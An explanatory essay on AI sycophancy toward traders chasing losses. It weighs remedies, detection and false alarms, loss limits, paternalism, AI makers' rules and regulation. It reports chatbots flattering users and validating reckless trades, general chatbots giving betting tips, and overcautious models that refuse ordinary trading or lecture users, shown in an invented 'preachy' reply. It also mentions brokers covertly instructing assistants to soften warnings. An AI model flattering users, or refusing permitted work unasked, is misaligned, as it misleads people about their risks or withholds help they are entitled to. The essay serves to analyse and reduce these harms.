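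The study did not cover finance, and language models did the scoring. Rewriting would also do little for a message that is already a question but assumes the decision to trade, such as which calls to buy before Thursday's earnings. It could even remove information needed for a good answer, such as the fact that the trader borrowed the money, so the rewriting should take out the trader's certainty but keep their circumstances.

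Filtering applies the same idea to information stored about the user. When Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove misleading preferences, GPT-5.2's accuracy recovered to 67 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's to 61 percent. This restored about half of the accuracy GPT-5.2 had lost and three-fifths of Gemini's loss. The filter missed some of the more technical preferences. Labelling each piece of information with a reliability score moderately improved some models' results.

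Making a chatbot less friendly would probably achieve little. Cinoo Lee, who studied sycophancy in personal advice with Cheng, says in O'Brien's *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (2026) that a more neutral tone made no difference when the content stayed the same. Cheng suggests telling chatbots to challenge their users more, perhaps by opening a reply with "Wait a minute".

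### Facts about the proposed trade

A chatbot that stops agreeing still has to offer the trader something useful. For the one-week calls, it could start by saying that the share must rise 6 percent by Friday for the trader to break even. If the share had risen that much in only 4 of the past 100 weeks, the chatbot should say so before any argument about the coming earnings. It could also give costs in dollars, which are easier to grasp than percentages. At the prices in the earlier example, buying the calls and immediately selling them would lose 50 dollars.

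Loss rates for the type of trade also help, but a badly chosen one can mislead. The Indian regulator's figure for derivatives traders is weak evidence of how one American buying one call will do, and a share of losers alone does not show how much people lost. The most useful figures would be the average result in dollars and the share of losers among the broker's own customers who made similar trades. European rules introduced in 2018 made brokers display the percentage of retail accounts that lost money on contracts for difference. The rules also limited leverage, so later changes in trading cannot show whether the warnings worked.

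The chatbot should also give the strongest argument against the trade instead of a list of weak ones. For the calls, the strongest argument is probably that the seller also knows about Thursday's earnings, so the price already allows for a jump. The trader needs a reason to expect a bigger jump than the seller does. A chatbot that argued equally hard against every investment would put people off sensible ones, and the models in the fraud experiment were already too wary of ordinary funds.

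After a win, the chatbot could work out how much of the gain came from the market and from leverage. Suppose the trader makes 12 percent in a week with a position twice the size of their stake, while the market rises 5 percent. The market and leverage together account for 10 of the 12 percentage points, and the other 2 could be skill or luck.

It takes many trades to tell skill from luck. A trader who picks the right direction 55 percent of the time would need about 600 trades to have an 80 percent chance of a record that someone guessing at random would match less than 5 percent of the time. Losses are often bad luck too, and an honest chatbot would have to say so. But a trader could take that as a reason to try again, so the reply should add that bad luck on one trade does not improve the odds on the next.

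Lessons about chance have done little to change how people gamble. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, randomly assigned 18,981 new casino customers to a 49-second video, a three-question quiz or neither. One quiz question was whether losing several times in a row makes a win more likely. Account records showed no significant difference in gambling between customers who got a lesson and those who didn't. Only 7 percent of customers finished the video when it was optional. Nearly everyone finished it when they had to watch it before playing, but they still gambled about as much as those who got no lesson.

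People may pay more attention to their own losses. Norsk Tipping also contacted customers from the 0.5 percent who had lost the most in the previous year. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 1,003 people in each of three groups. One group got a phone call, another a letter and the third neither. The callers asked customers to guess how much they had lost, offered to tell them the true figure, and encouraged them to think about their gambling. They also explained how to set limits or take a break. The calls averaged six minutes.

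Over the next 12 months, expected losses (the amount staked times the company's advantage in each game) fell by 30 percent in the phone group, 13 percent in the letter group and 7 percent in the group that was not contacted. These figures appear to cover only people the company reached. Staff spoke to 633 of the 1,003 people they meant to call, so the average effect on everyone assigned a call would probably be smaller. It is still an unusually large and lasting change in real gambling. A chatbot with access to a trader's account could offer the same kind of feedback, though a written message might work more like the letter than the call.

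Croom's experiments suggest showing the trader's record as fixed text, since chatting seemed to make people overrate their own ability.

### Limits set in advance

Before starting, a trader could also tell the assistant how much they are willing to lose that evening, how large a position they will take and when they will stop. The assistant would save these limits and repeat them when relevant. The trader who lost 400 dollars on bitcoin had planned to lose no more than about 200, and the assistant could have reminded them of that figure before they asked how to win the money back. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies that suggest gamblers who see reminders of their limits are more likely to keep to them.

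Persuading people to set limits may not be enough to reduce their losses. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 new slots players at an online gambling company in Finland for 90 days. The company randomly chose which customers to ask to set a deposit limit. About 45 percent of those it asked during registration set one, compared with 6.5 percent of those it did not ask. Yet the customers it asked lost about as much as those it did not, even among the most active tenth.

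One explanation is that half the customers played on three days or fewer, which left little gambling to prevent. But 47 percent of those who set a limit during registration reached it at least once, so many limits were low enough to matter. Customers could also choose any amount, and 31 percent of those who set a limit during registration later raised or removed it. A trader could likewise set a limit too high to be useful, or change it when it began to restrict them.

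A chatbot is badly suited to enforcing a limit, because the trader can argue with it and a sycophantic one may help rewrite the plan. The broker's software could enforce the limit instead, so that nothing in the conversation can change it. The Finnish company applied lower limits immediately but made customers wait seven days for higher ones. A broker could make traders wait until the next day to raise a limit, but always let them lower it or close a position immediately. A sudden price move could still push the loss past the limit before the broker could close the position.

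### Signs of chasing, and false alarms

In the Finnish trial, customers who raised or removed a limit lost more than those who left theirs alone, so a request to raise a limit could be a warning sign. Other warning signs include phrases such as "win it back", positions that grow after each loss, and borrowed money. A chatbot without access to the account can use only what the trader writes, but a broker's assistant may also have access to deposits and trades.

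Gambling companies already look for similar patterns. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, compared the account records of 1,287 online casino players with their answers to a questionnaire about gambling problems. Problem gamblers lost more and deposited money more often per session, and they emptied their accounts more often. For traders, the equivalent of repeated deposits might be several transfers to the broker in one evening. The players chose to answer the questionnaire, so they may not have been typical customers.

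Language models can also detect signs of problem gambling in what people write. Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024), in *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, trained one on posts from a German gambling forum. About 95 percent of the posts it flagged contained such signs, according to human readers. The model's overall score of 0.71, which combines this figure with the share of posts containing such signs that it flagged, implies that it missed about 43 percent of them.

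The flags from a detector that works well on a gambling forum could be wrong much more often on a brokerage app, where a smaller share of users have a problem. Suppose an app has 2,000 users, of whom 100 have a problem. Its detector correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a problem | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Has no problem | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
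| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 175 flagged users, or 46 percent, have a problem. If just 20 of the 2,000 users had one, the same detector would flag 115 people, of whom 16 would have a problem. Repeated checks would produce more false alarms. If every weekly check had an independent 5 percent chance of flagging a trader without a problem, that trader would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 12 weeks. In practice, the checks would probably flag the same people repeatedly.

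The assistant should therefore respond in a way that does little harm when the flag is wrong. A short question takes the 95 wrongly flagged traders a few seconds to answer. Suspending their accounts would needlessly stop them from trading, and could trap them in losing positions if it also stopped them from selling. Telling them they have a gambling problem would be false and might make them ignore a later warning that was justified.

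The answer to the question also provides more evidence. Suppose 60 percent of the flagged traders with a problem reply that they are trying to recover a loss, and 10 percent of the other flagged traders do. That leaves 48 people with a problem and about 10 without, so the assistant would be right about 83 percent of the time. A firmer step, such as offering to lock the evening's loss limit, would then be easier to justify. But the assistant would have missed 52 of the original 100, which is a reason to show costs and offer limits to everyone.

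### Three replies to one message

Suppose the trader who has lost 400 dollars on bitcoin writes: "Down 400 tonight. It has to bounce soon, so I'm opening a 20,000 dollar position to win it back. Good plan?" Earlier, the trader told the assistant that they would stop after losing 200 dollars. A round trip costs 0.3 percent, as in the earlier example. The three replies below are invented.

| Reply | Text |
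|---|---|
| Validating | "Rough night, but your instinct is sound. Bitcoin often rebounds after a drop like this, and a 2 percent rise gets you back to even. Pick your entry and stay disciplined." |
| Preachy | "This is gambling, and gamblers lose everything. You should never try to win back losses. Please stop trading and seek professional help. I can't discuss this any further." |
| Useful | "I wouldn't open it. A 2 percent rise would make 400 dollars, less about 60 in costs. A 2 percent fall would take tonight's loss to about 860, and you planned to stop at 200. The earlier fall doesn't mean a bounce is due. Would you want this position if you hadn't lost the 400? I can save the idea so you can look at it again tomorrow." |

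The validating reply is persuasive partly because bitcoin does sometimes rebound after a fall. But it omits the equally large loss from a 2 percent fall, and it doesn't challenge the idea that the trader has to break even that evening. Its arithmetic is also slightly wrong, because after costs the price would have to rise 2.3 percent for the trader to break even. The advice to stay disciplined has no practical meaning here, since the disciplined choice would have been to stop at 200 dollars.

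The preachy reply is right that the trade is a bad idea, but it exaggerates, and a trader who knows that not everyone loses everything has an excuse to dismiss the rest. It also diagnoses a problem from one message, which the false-alarm example shows is risky. It ends the conversation just when the trader might have said more, and the trader could take the same plan to another chatbot.

In the useful reply, the assistant disagrees just as clearly but gives the trader something to check. It compares the possible gain with the possible loss and quotes the trader's own limit rather than a general rule. Its question is the test for loss-chasing described earlier. Its offer to save the idea lets the trader wait without admitting that the idea was wrong.

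This could still fail. The trader might answer that they would take the position anyway, or give a reason the chatbot has not considered. If the reason concerns bitcoin, the chatbot should assess it. If the trader only repeats that the price must bounce, more arguments are unlikely to help, and the chatbot should not help plan the trade. Whether the broker should then allow the trade is a separate decision.

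### Pauses, caps and referral

A pause gives the trader time to reconsider, and the assistant can use that time to ask a question on the screen. Bjørseth and colleagues combined 18 studies of messages that interrupted gambling. On average, the messages reduced gambling by 0.5 standard deviations, which means that about seven in ten people who did not see them would gamble more than a typical person who did. The studies measured behaviour directly, but some were laboratory studies without real gambling customers. The effects were short-term and varied widely between studies.

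*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a later review, describes the evidence as mixed. In one study it covers, warnings slowed people down when they were winning but not when they were losing. In another, negative messages and messages that asked people to judge their own behaviour were associated with more gambling. An assistant that relied on warnings might therefore fail to slow down losing traders, who most need a pause.

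A longer delay may let the wish to recover a loss fade. British rules already make many first-time cryptocurrency customers wait 24 hours before they can invest, but this does not slow down an experienced trader who has just lost money. There seem to be no trials of cooling-off periods after trading losses. A simple version would delay only new positions larger than the last losing one, and let the trader close existing positions at any time.

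Spending caps limit the damage even if the trader is just as keen to continue, but they have to be low enough to affect someone. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin. Only 160 customers (0.3 percent) exceeded the company's deposit limits, and their betting was slightly worse afterwards.

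Limits on leverage have the strongest evidence from real trading. In 2010, American regulators capped the leverage that retail customers could use to trade currencies. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2018) compared traders affected by the cap with traders who were not, before and after it took effect. The cap reduced trading volume by 23 percent and the losses of high-leverage traders by 40 percent. It did not affect the gap between brokers' buying and selling prices, so the remaining traders did not pay more to trade.

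The European cap of 2018 had a less clear-cut result. Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, studied customers of an international broker before and after Europe halved the maximum leverage for contracts on individual shares, from ten times the stake to five. Customers moved to shares that were about 7 percent more volatile on average and traded cryptocurrencies more often. The volatility of a leveraged position is the asset's volatility times the leverage. For someone who always used the maximum, the change would therefore be from 10 times the original share's volatility to

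5 × 1.07 = 5.35 times,

which is still a fall of about 46 percent. The cap reduced risk, but by less than the lower leverage alone would suggest.

Returns improved on average after the European cap, but not for traders who had previously used high leverage. This conflicts with the American finding that high-leverage traders lost much less. One possible reason is that the high-leverage traders in Pelster's study also shifted the most toward riskier assets. The European rule limited leverage on cryptocurrency contracts to twice the stake, a fifth of what Robinhood offers on perpetual futures.

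Self-exclusion, in which people bar themselves from gambling for a period, is harder to evaluate because people choose it. Auer and Griffiths point out that many problem gamblers never exclude themselves, and that many people who do have no gambling problem. They cite research in which just over half the customers who closed their accounts for six months had opened them within the previous week. Comparing people who exclude themselves with other gamblers would therefore not show what the ban achieved. A broker could offer a narrower ban, such as six months without options or borrowing, and still let the customer buy and sell shares.

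Referral is the right step for someone whose trading is out of control, but few people with gambling problems get treatment. In the survey in *Making Change*, 10 to 14 percent of people with signs of a problem had sought treatment. Weragoda and colleagues hoped their chatbot Gabi would reach people earlier. During the 28-day pilot, two of the 31 participants agreed to a referral and one completed a course of therapy. The pilot did not test whether Gabi reduced gambling.

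Gabi's design suggests what a trading assistant would need. Psychiatrists and nurses from outside the research team checked its replies to messages that hinted at suicide, and therapists read the conversations every weekday morning. It declined when participants tried to get betting tips, once by asking it to pick a number and a colour in an imaginary game. But in the test reported by Tulane University, general-purpose chatbots kept giving tips.

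An assistant that refers a trader for help should also stop suggesting trades for the rest of the conversation. It should give a crisis number at the first hint of suicide, because an unnecessary phone number does very little harm.

### Other apps and the broker's income

Any of these measures can fail if the trader goes elsewhere. Suppose a broker's cap prevents all of a trader's loss-making trades on its app, but a fraction *s* of them moves to another app where each trade loses *m* times as much. The trader's loss is then *s* × *m* times the original. If 40 percent of the trades move and each loses twice as much, the cap reduces the total loss by only 20 percent. If more than half move at that rate of loss, the trader loses more than without the cap.

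Studies disagree about how often gamblers who face a limit at one company gamble at another. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* surveyed heavy online gamblers in Sweden after one company imposed a weekly deposit limit on them by government order. Many had since gambled with other companies, and online casino gambling elsewhere was especially common among those at risk of a problem. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey of 2,352 customers in Norway, very few of whom gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit. Both results rely on self-reports. Pelster found forum posts by traders looking for foreign brokers that the European cap did not cover, but his data could not show how many switched.

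Switching chatbots is even easier than switching brokers, since it takes a few seconds and doesn't require moving money. A limit in the broker's software would apply whichever chatbot the trader used, but it wouldn't apply at another broker. Germany addresses this problem in online sports betting with a monthly deposit limit of 1,000 euros across all licensed companies, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. A shared limit for leveraged trading would be harder to design, because large deposits are normal for wealthy investors and some traders need to add money to keep a sensible position open.

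Brokers also have a reason to choose weak measures, because many earn more when customers trade more. The American leverage cap cut brokers' operating capital by 25 percent. In gambling, a small group in difficulty can provide much of the income. Weragoda and colleagues report that 15 percent of regular slot-machine players in Australia have a gambling problem, and that these players account for 40 percent of the machines' revenue. Makers of general-purpose chatbots do not depend on trading in this way, but flattery may still help them keep users.

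Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has tested app features that attract attention without giving useful information. In *Digital engagement practices*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) had more than 9,000 people use a simulated trading app. Frequent notifications about price moves increased the number of trades by 11 percent, and points that improved people's chances in a prize draw increased it by 12 percent, even though the draw was worth only a tenth of a penny to each participant on average. Flashing prices and a table of the best traders had no significant effect on the number of trades, and none of the four features made people's final portfolios significantly riskier.

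Evidence from real trading is similar. Gathergood and colleagues cite a study in which notifications about large price moves raised trading on Robinhood by 25 percent immediately after they arrived. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that later FCA research found significantly worse returns among customers of apps with more of these features, though such apps may also attract people who trade badly. One notification in the simulated app began, "Is it time to buy or sell?" An assistant that started conversations this way could easily undo the benefit of giving careful answers later.

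A broker could also use a hidden instruction like Mezzi's to weaken an assistant's warnings without outsiders noticing. British rules already require financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and using features that exploit customers' biases. To check compliance, a regulator could send the assistant the same trading plans every month, with and without signs of loss-chasing, and compare the replies. The regulator could also ask the broker for customers' returns after costs, since an assistant that validates customers' plans would score better on the number of trades or satisfied users.

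## Respecting a trader's right to take risks

An assistant can tell traders the truth about a bet without taking any choice away from them, so most remedies for sycophancy do not conflict with a trader's right to take risks. Delays, refusals and blocked orders do conflict with it, and they need a better justification than the fact that most speculators lose money. The companies that make the models mostly favor leaving the choice to the user. American securities law also largely leaves people alone when they choose their own trades, although some members of Congress have asked whether that should change when an AI agent is involved.

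### The case for restraint

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something or to stop them. He gives the example of a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may grab them, because they do not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them cross, since only they can judge whether crossing is worth the danger. A speculative trade is usually like the second case, because a loss is possible but not certain. Mill makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or "in some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking clearly, which could describe a trader late in an evening of losses.

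Some people also trade for pleasure. For *Trading as Entertainment?* (2009), the economists Daniel Dorn and Paul Sengmueller combined a survey of more than 1,000 customers of a German discount broker with their trading records. Customers who said they enjoyed investing or gambling turned over their portfolios at about twice the rate of the others. At the trading costs used earlier, turning over a 10,000-dollar account once a month costs about 350 dollars a year, which is cheap for a hobby. But pleasure justifies the cost only if traders know what they are paying. Someone who would happily pay 350 dollars a year for fun, but is paying 1,650 and believes they are making money, has not agreed to the higher cost.

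Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, has an obvious commercial interest in the same argument. Axios' *Robinhood CEO* (2025) reports his view that AI will not replace human traders in the foreseeable future, and quotes him as saying that "Traders legitimately enjoy trading." The German data suggest that some of them do.

A few people are also good at day trading, like the small minority in Taiwan who reliably profit from it. A chatbot that discouraged every day trader would usually be right, but it would hinder the few whose judgment is better than its advice.

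A chatbot also knows little about what a loss would mean to the user. The $1,000 the trader wants to spend on one-week calls could be a thousandth of their savings or this month's rent. A broker's assistant may have access to the trading account, but not to information about the user's mortgage, credit-card debt or partner's salary. It can ask about these, but people may not want to discuss their debts with a trading app, and someone hiding a loss has a reason to lie.

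### The case for stepping in

People do not always stand by the choices they make while losing, as with the currency traders who moved their own loss limits. These traders had two conflicting wishes, formed a few hours apart, and honoring either limit overrides one of them. The earlier wish seems to deserve more weight, because people broke their plans even in experiments where they had nothing new to learn. But a change of plan does not prove a loss of control, because calm people also make mistakes, such as setting a limit so tight that an ordinary price move triggers it.

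Asking traders the next day whether they regret a trade is a poor way to find out which wish was really theirs. As in the doubling example, traders who ignore a warning and carry on may nearly always be glad they did. The question has to come before the trader knows the result, so an assistant could save the trade idea overnight and ask in the morning, before showing the price, whether the trader still wants the position.

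Losses also fall on people who had no say in the trade. Mill's argument protects people who risk what is theirs, so it does little to defend betting a partner's half of the rent. But families also bear the cost when someone opens a restaurant that fails, and few people would want an app to stop someone from opening one. Shared losses are a good reason for an assistant to ask who else depends on the money, but a weaker reason to refuse to help, because the assistant hears from only one member of the family.

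### Soft, hard and asymmetric paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Soft paternalism does so only when a choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary, or for just long enough to find out. Hard paternalism overrides even a calm and informed choice. Grabbing someone who does not know that the bridge is unsafe is soft paternalism, and keeping them off it after they have read the engineer's report is hard. (Some economists use "soft" for any gentle method, such as a reminder, whatever the person's state of mind.)

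A broker with millions of customers can't examine each one's state of mind. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose looking at how a rule affects everyone it applies to. They call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make errors and costs everyone else little or nothing. Let *p* be the share of people who would otherwise make the error, *B* the average benefit to each of them, and *C* the average cost to each of the others. Leaving out the cost of running the scheme and any change in firms' profits, both of which Camerer and colleagues include, the benefits exceed the costs if

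*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose a broker delays any position larger than the customer's last losing one until the next day, and this saves each customer with a trading problem 100 dollars on average. If 5 percent of customers have a problem, as in the earlier false-alarm example, the delay is worthwhile only if it costs each of the others less than about 5 dollars. If the broker delays only the customers its detector has flagged, of whom 46 percent have a problem, the delay is worthwhile even if it costs each of the others up to 84 dollars. A delay that cost them that much would no longer be asymmetric, though, because 84 dollars is not a small cost to impose on someone who has done nothing wrong.

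Including the broker's profits weakens the case for the delay, because part of what the trader saves is income the broker loses. If every dollar counts equally, that part of the benefit disappears. The case then depends on 100 dollars mattering more to someone short of rent than to a brokerage's shareholders, which is easy to believe.

Robinhood's approval setting, which is on by default in the in-app version, is an example of asymmetric paternalism. It gives careless customers a chance to catch a mistake, while confident customers lose only the time it takes to change the setting.

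### Four traders

The three approaches give different advice about four invented traders.

| Trader | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism | Asymmetric paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner curious about one-week calls | Explain that the calls can expire worthless, check that the beginner understands, then help | Refuse to help with options | Show every customer the break-even price before their first option |
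| A skilled options trader with years of profits | No reason to interfere | Block positions above a fixed size | Show the same figure, and let the trader switch it off |
| Someone chasing a loss with rent money | Ask about the loss and delay the trade until morning | Refuse the trade both that night and in the morning | Delay any customer's position that is larger than their last losing one |
| A user who asked in advance to be stopped | Enforce the limit until the user changes it while calm | Enforce the limit even if the user calmly withdraws it | Offer every customer an optional limit that takes a day to raise |

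The beginner's problem is ignorance, which an explanation can fix. If the beginner then spends 200 dollars on call options to see what happens and loses it, that may be a cheap lesson. An early win could cost more in the long run because beginners easily mistake luck for skill, but it would not be sensible for an assistant to try to prevent people from winning.

Hard paternalism works worst for skilled traders. A large options position can protect shares a trader already owns, so blocking it could leave the trader at greater risk.

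The trader who bets the rent money is the hardest case. Soft paternalism supports a delay, because this trader may be too agitated to think clearly. But if they know the odds and still want the position after a night's sleep, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop them. The remaining objection is that the trade could harm whoever shares the home, and preventing harm to others is not paternalism. An assistant could reasonably decline to help plan the trade for that reason, even if the broker still let the trader place it.

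Enforcing the fourth user's limit carries out that user's own decision, but the same user may type "ignore what I said earlier" at midnight. Delaying any increase in the limit by a day solves most of this problem, because a considered change of mind will last that long and an impulse may not.

### When candour turns into pressure

Candour does not limit a trader's autonomy and usually supports it. A trader who is told that the share has to rise 6 percent by Friday can still buy the calls. Flattery also leaves them free to buy, but it misleads them about what they are choosing. Someone who buys the calls because a chatbot praised their feel for the market chooses less freely than someone who buys them knowing the odds.

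A trader who asks how to enter an order might object to getting an opinion on it, and someone trading for fun may not want to hear the cost every time. This is a fair complaint about repeated warnings but a less convincing one about the first, because people can't decide to ignore a cost they have never heard of. The assistant could mention the cost once and let the trader turn off later reminders.

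An assistant can also steer people by choosing which true facts to mention. Giving only reasons against a trade would be as slanted as giving only reasons for it. Developers could test for this by checking whether the assistant mentions the same kinds of fact, such as how often the share has moved by a given amount in a week, when they favour a trade as when they count against it.

A warning becomes pressure when it influences a trader by some means other than informing them. Repeating the break-even price to a trader who has already understood it can only wear them down. Exaggerating the chance of ruin or demanding a new justification before every order might prevent some bad trades, but by frightening or exhausting people. It would also put them off good trades.

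A simple test of an assistant's wording is whether it would work just as well if the assistant explained why it chose it. The assistant can tell a trader that it mentioned the 200-dollar limit because the trader asked it to, but admitting that it mentioned the trader's children because guilt makes people stop would weaken the appeal. If the trader has said the money is for rent, asking who else depends on it also passes, because the answer matters to the decision.

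### What the makers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

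These two values can conflict when someone wants to make a reckless trade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on such conflicts, which says that a model that optimises for immediate approval fails its users, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or more time to think, and it can raise these points. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who might regret sending an angry email, and a trader about to open a 20,000-dollar position to win back 400 dollars is in a similar situation. Mowshowitz's summary is that the AI should warn people that they are being foolish but let them go ahead.

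The Spec also tells models to be objective by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. A trader who asks for the best case for buying the calls can therefore get it, while one who only sounds excited should get an objective assessment. A broker that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models is a developer, so it could presumably ask for an optimistic perspective too. The Spec's fixed principles prohibit using the models for manipulation, but a cheerful tone about options might not count as manipulation.

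The rules seem less suited to the user who asked in advance to be stopped. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source if the two conflict (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz describes the order of authority as fundamentally unchanged in 2026. Taken literally, this rule lets a user who said "hold me to 200 dollars" at seven cancel that request by saying "ignore my limit" at midnight. Developers' instructions outrank users', so a broker could protect the limit by putting it in its own instructions, although its trading software would enforce it more reliably.

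OpenAI's models have not always followed its rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an earlier revision of the Spec already called for "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Spec prohibited excessive sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

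Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. That presumption does not seem to cover a bet with a family's rent. The constitution also tells Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing, avoid flattery, and encourage only reliance that people would endorse on reflection. It counts needless caveats and unrequested moralising as failures too. Claude may influence people with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This would permit Claude to ask about the rent, but not to try to frighten the trader.

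### "Sometimes they'll fight you"

A broker may not welcome a model that follows such rules. On Robinhood's second-quarter earnings call in July 2026, an analyst asked what the company had learned from its first customers with trading agents, and how their investments were performing. The transcript (Robinhood, 2026) contains no answer about performance. Tenev said that connecting an outside agent took technical skill and that the models were often unfamiliar with trading. "Sometimes they'll fight you," he said, explaining that the models say they don't really want to trade and customers have to work hard to get what they want. Robinhood was working on both problems, and two months later it announced its in-app agents.

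The remark shows that a large broker sees a model's reluctance as something to fix. It is only weak evidence that reluctance costs money, because Tenev gave no figure for lost trades or customers. But Robinhood has a clear incentive to reduce that reluctance. Its revenue that quarter was a record 1.3 billion dollars, up 32 percent from a year earlier, which the company attributed partly to record trading volumes in most types of asset.

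Fixing this reluctance could be good for customers. A model that says only that it doesn't want to trade gives them no useful information, and it might be refusing to buy an index fund. Customers lose nothing if Robinhood teaches models how orders work, but if it also makes them less willing to point out a bad trade, customers lose frank warnings that had left them free to trade. Tenev did not say whether he meant only the first change or both, and customers would struggle to tell from the models' replies.

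### What human brokers and advisers owe their clients

American brokers have little duty to consider whether a trade is wise when the customer chose it, but much stronger duties when they recommend it. Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when making recommendations, and not to put their own interests first. They need reasonable grounds to believe that each recommendation suits the customer and that a series of recommended trades is not excessive. Investment advisers owe their clients a broader fiduciary duty of care and loyalty, which applies throughout the relationship.

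Even a fiduciary can't forbid clients to trade with their own money. An adviser has to learn about the client's means and say when a plan is unsuitable, but the client may ignore the advice. Riskier products bring extra checks. American brokers have to look into customers' finances and experience before approving them to trade options. Under British and EU rules, firms that sell complex products without advice have to ask customers what they know about the products and warn those who seem to know too little. These customers can often go ahead anyway, so the warning is closer to soft paternalism than to hard.

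An AI agent can switch between these roles within one conversation. If a customer tells it to buy 1,000 dollars' worth of a particular call option, it acts like a broker taking an order. If the customer asks which call to buy, and the agent looks at the account and names one, that would count as a recommendation from a human broker. A broker who called a bet made with rent money "sound" without asking about the customer's finances would probably break the best-interest rule.

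Robinhood does not regard hosting agents as giving advice. It classifies the outside agents that customers connect as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). That position seems harder to maintain for the in-app version, where Robinhood itself supplies the agent and the list of models. The company also wants to do more than take orders. On the July call, Tenev said customers had typically found their ideas elsewhere and come to Robinhood to place the trade, and that its new social network would help them generate ideas too.

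### Questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about trading agents. Bill Foster of Illinois and Brad Sherman of California led the letter. Finder reports that they asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether existing rules can apply to agents at all. They also raised the risk that agents trained on similar data will all make the same trades. Public had launched its agents only on 31 March, and Coinbase on 11 June.

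In the letter, lawmakers asked Atkins to reply by 31 July, four days after Finder published its article. Finder's headline calls this an SEC inquiry, but the lawmakers were questioning the SEC, which was not investigating a broker. They accused nobody of wrongdoing, and the letter does not change any rule.

It does urge the SEC to revisit a rule it proposed in 2023 and withdrew in June 2025. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. It could have applied to flattery, because a broker that made its assistant agreeable to increase trading would be putting its own income ahead of its customers' interests. It probably would not have helped a trader who gets the same flattery from a general-purpose chatbot and then places the order alone.
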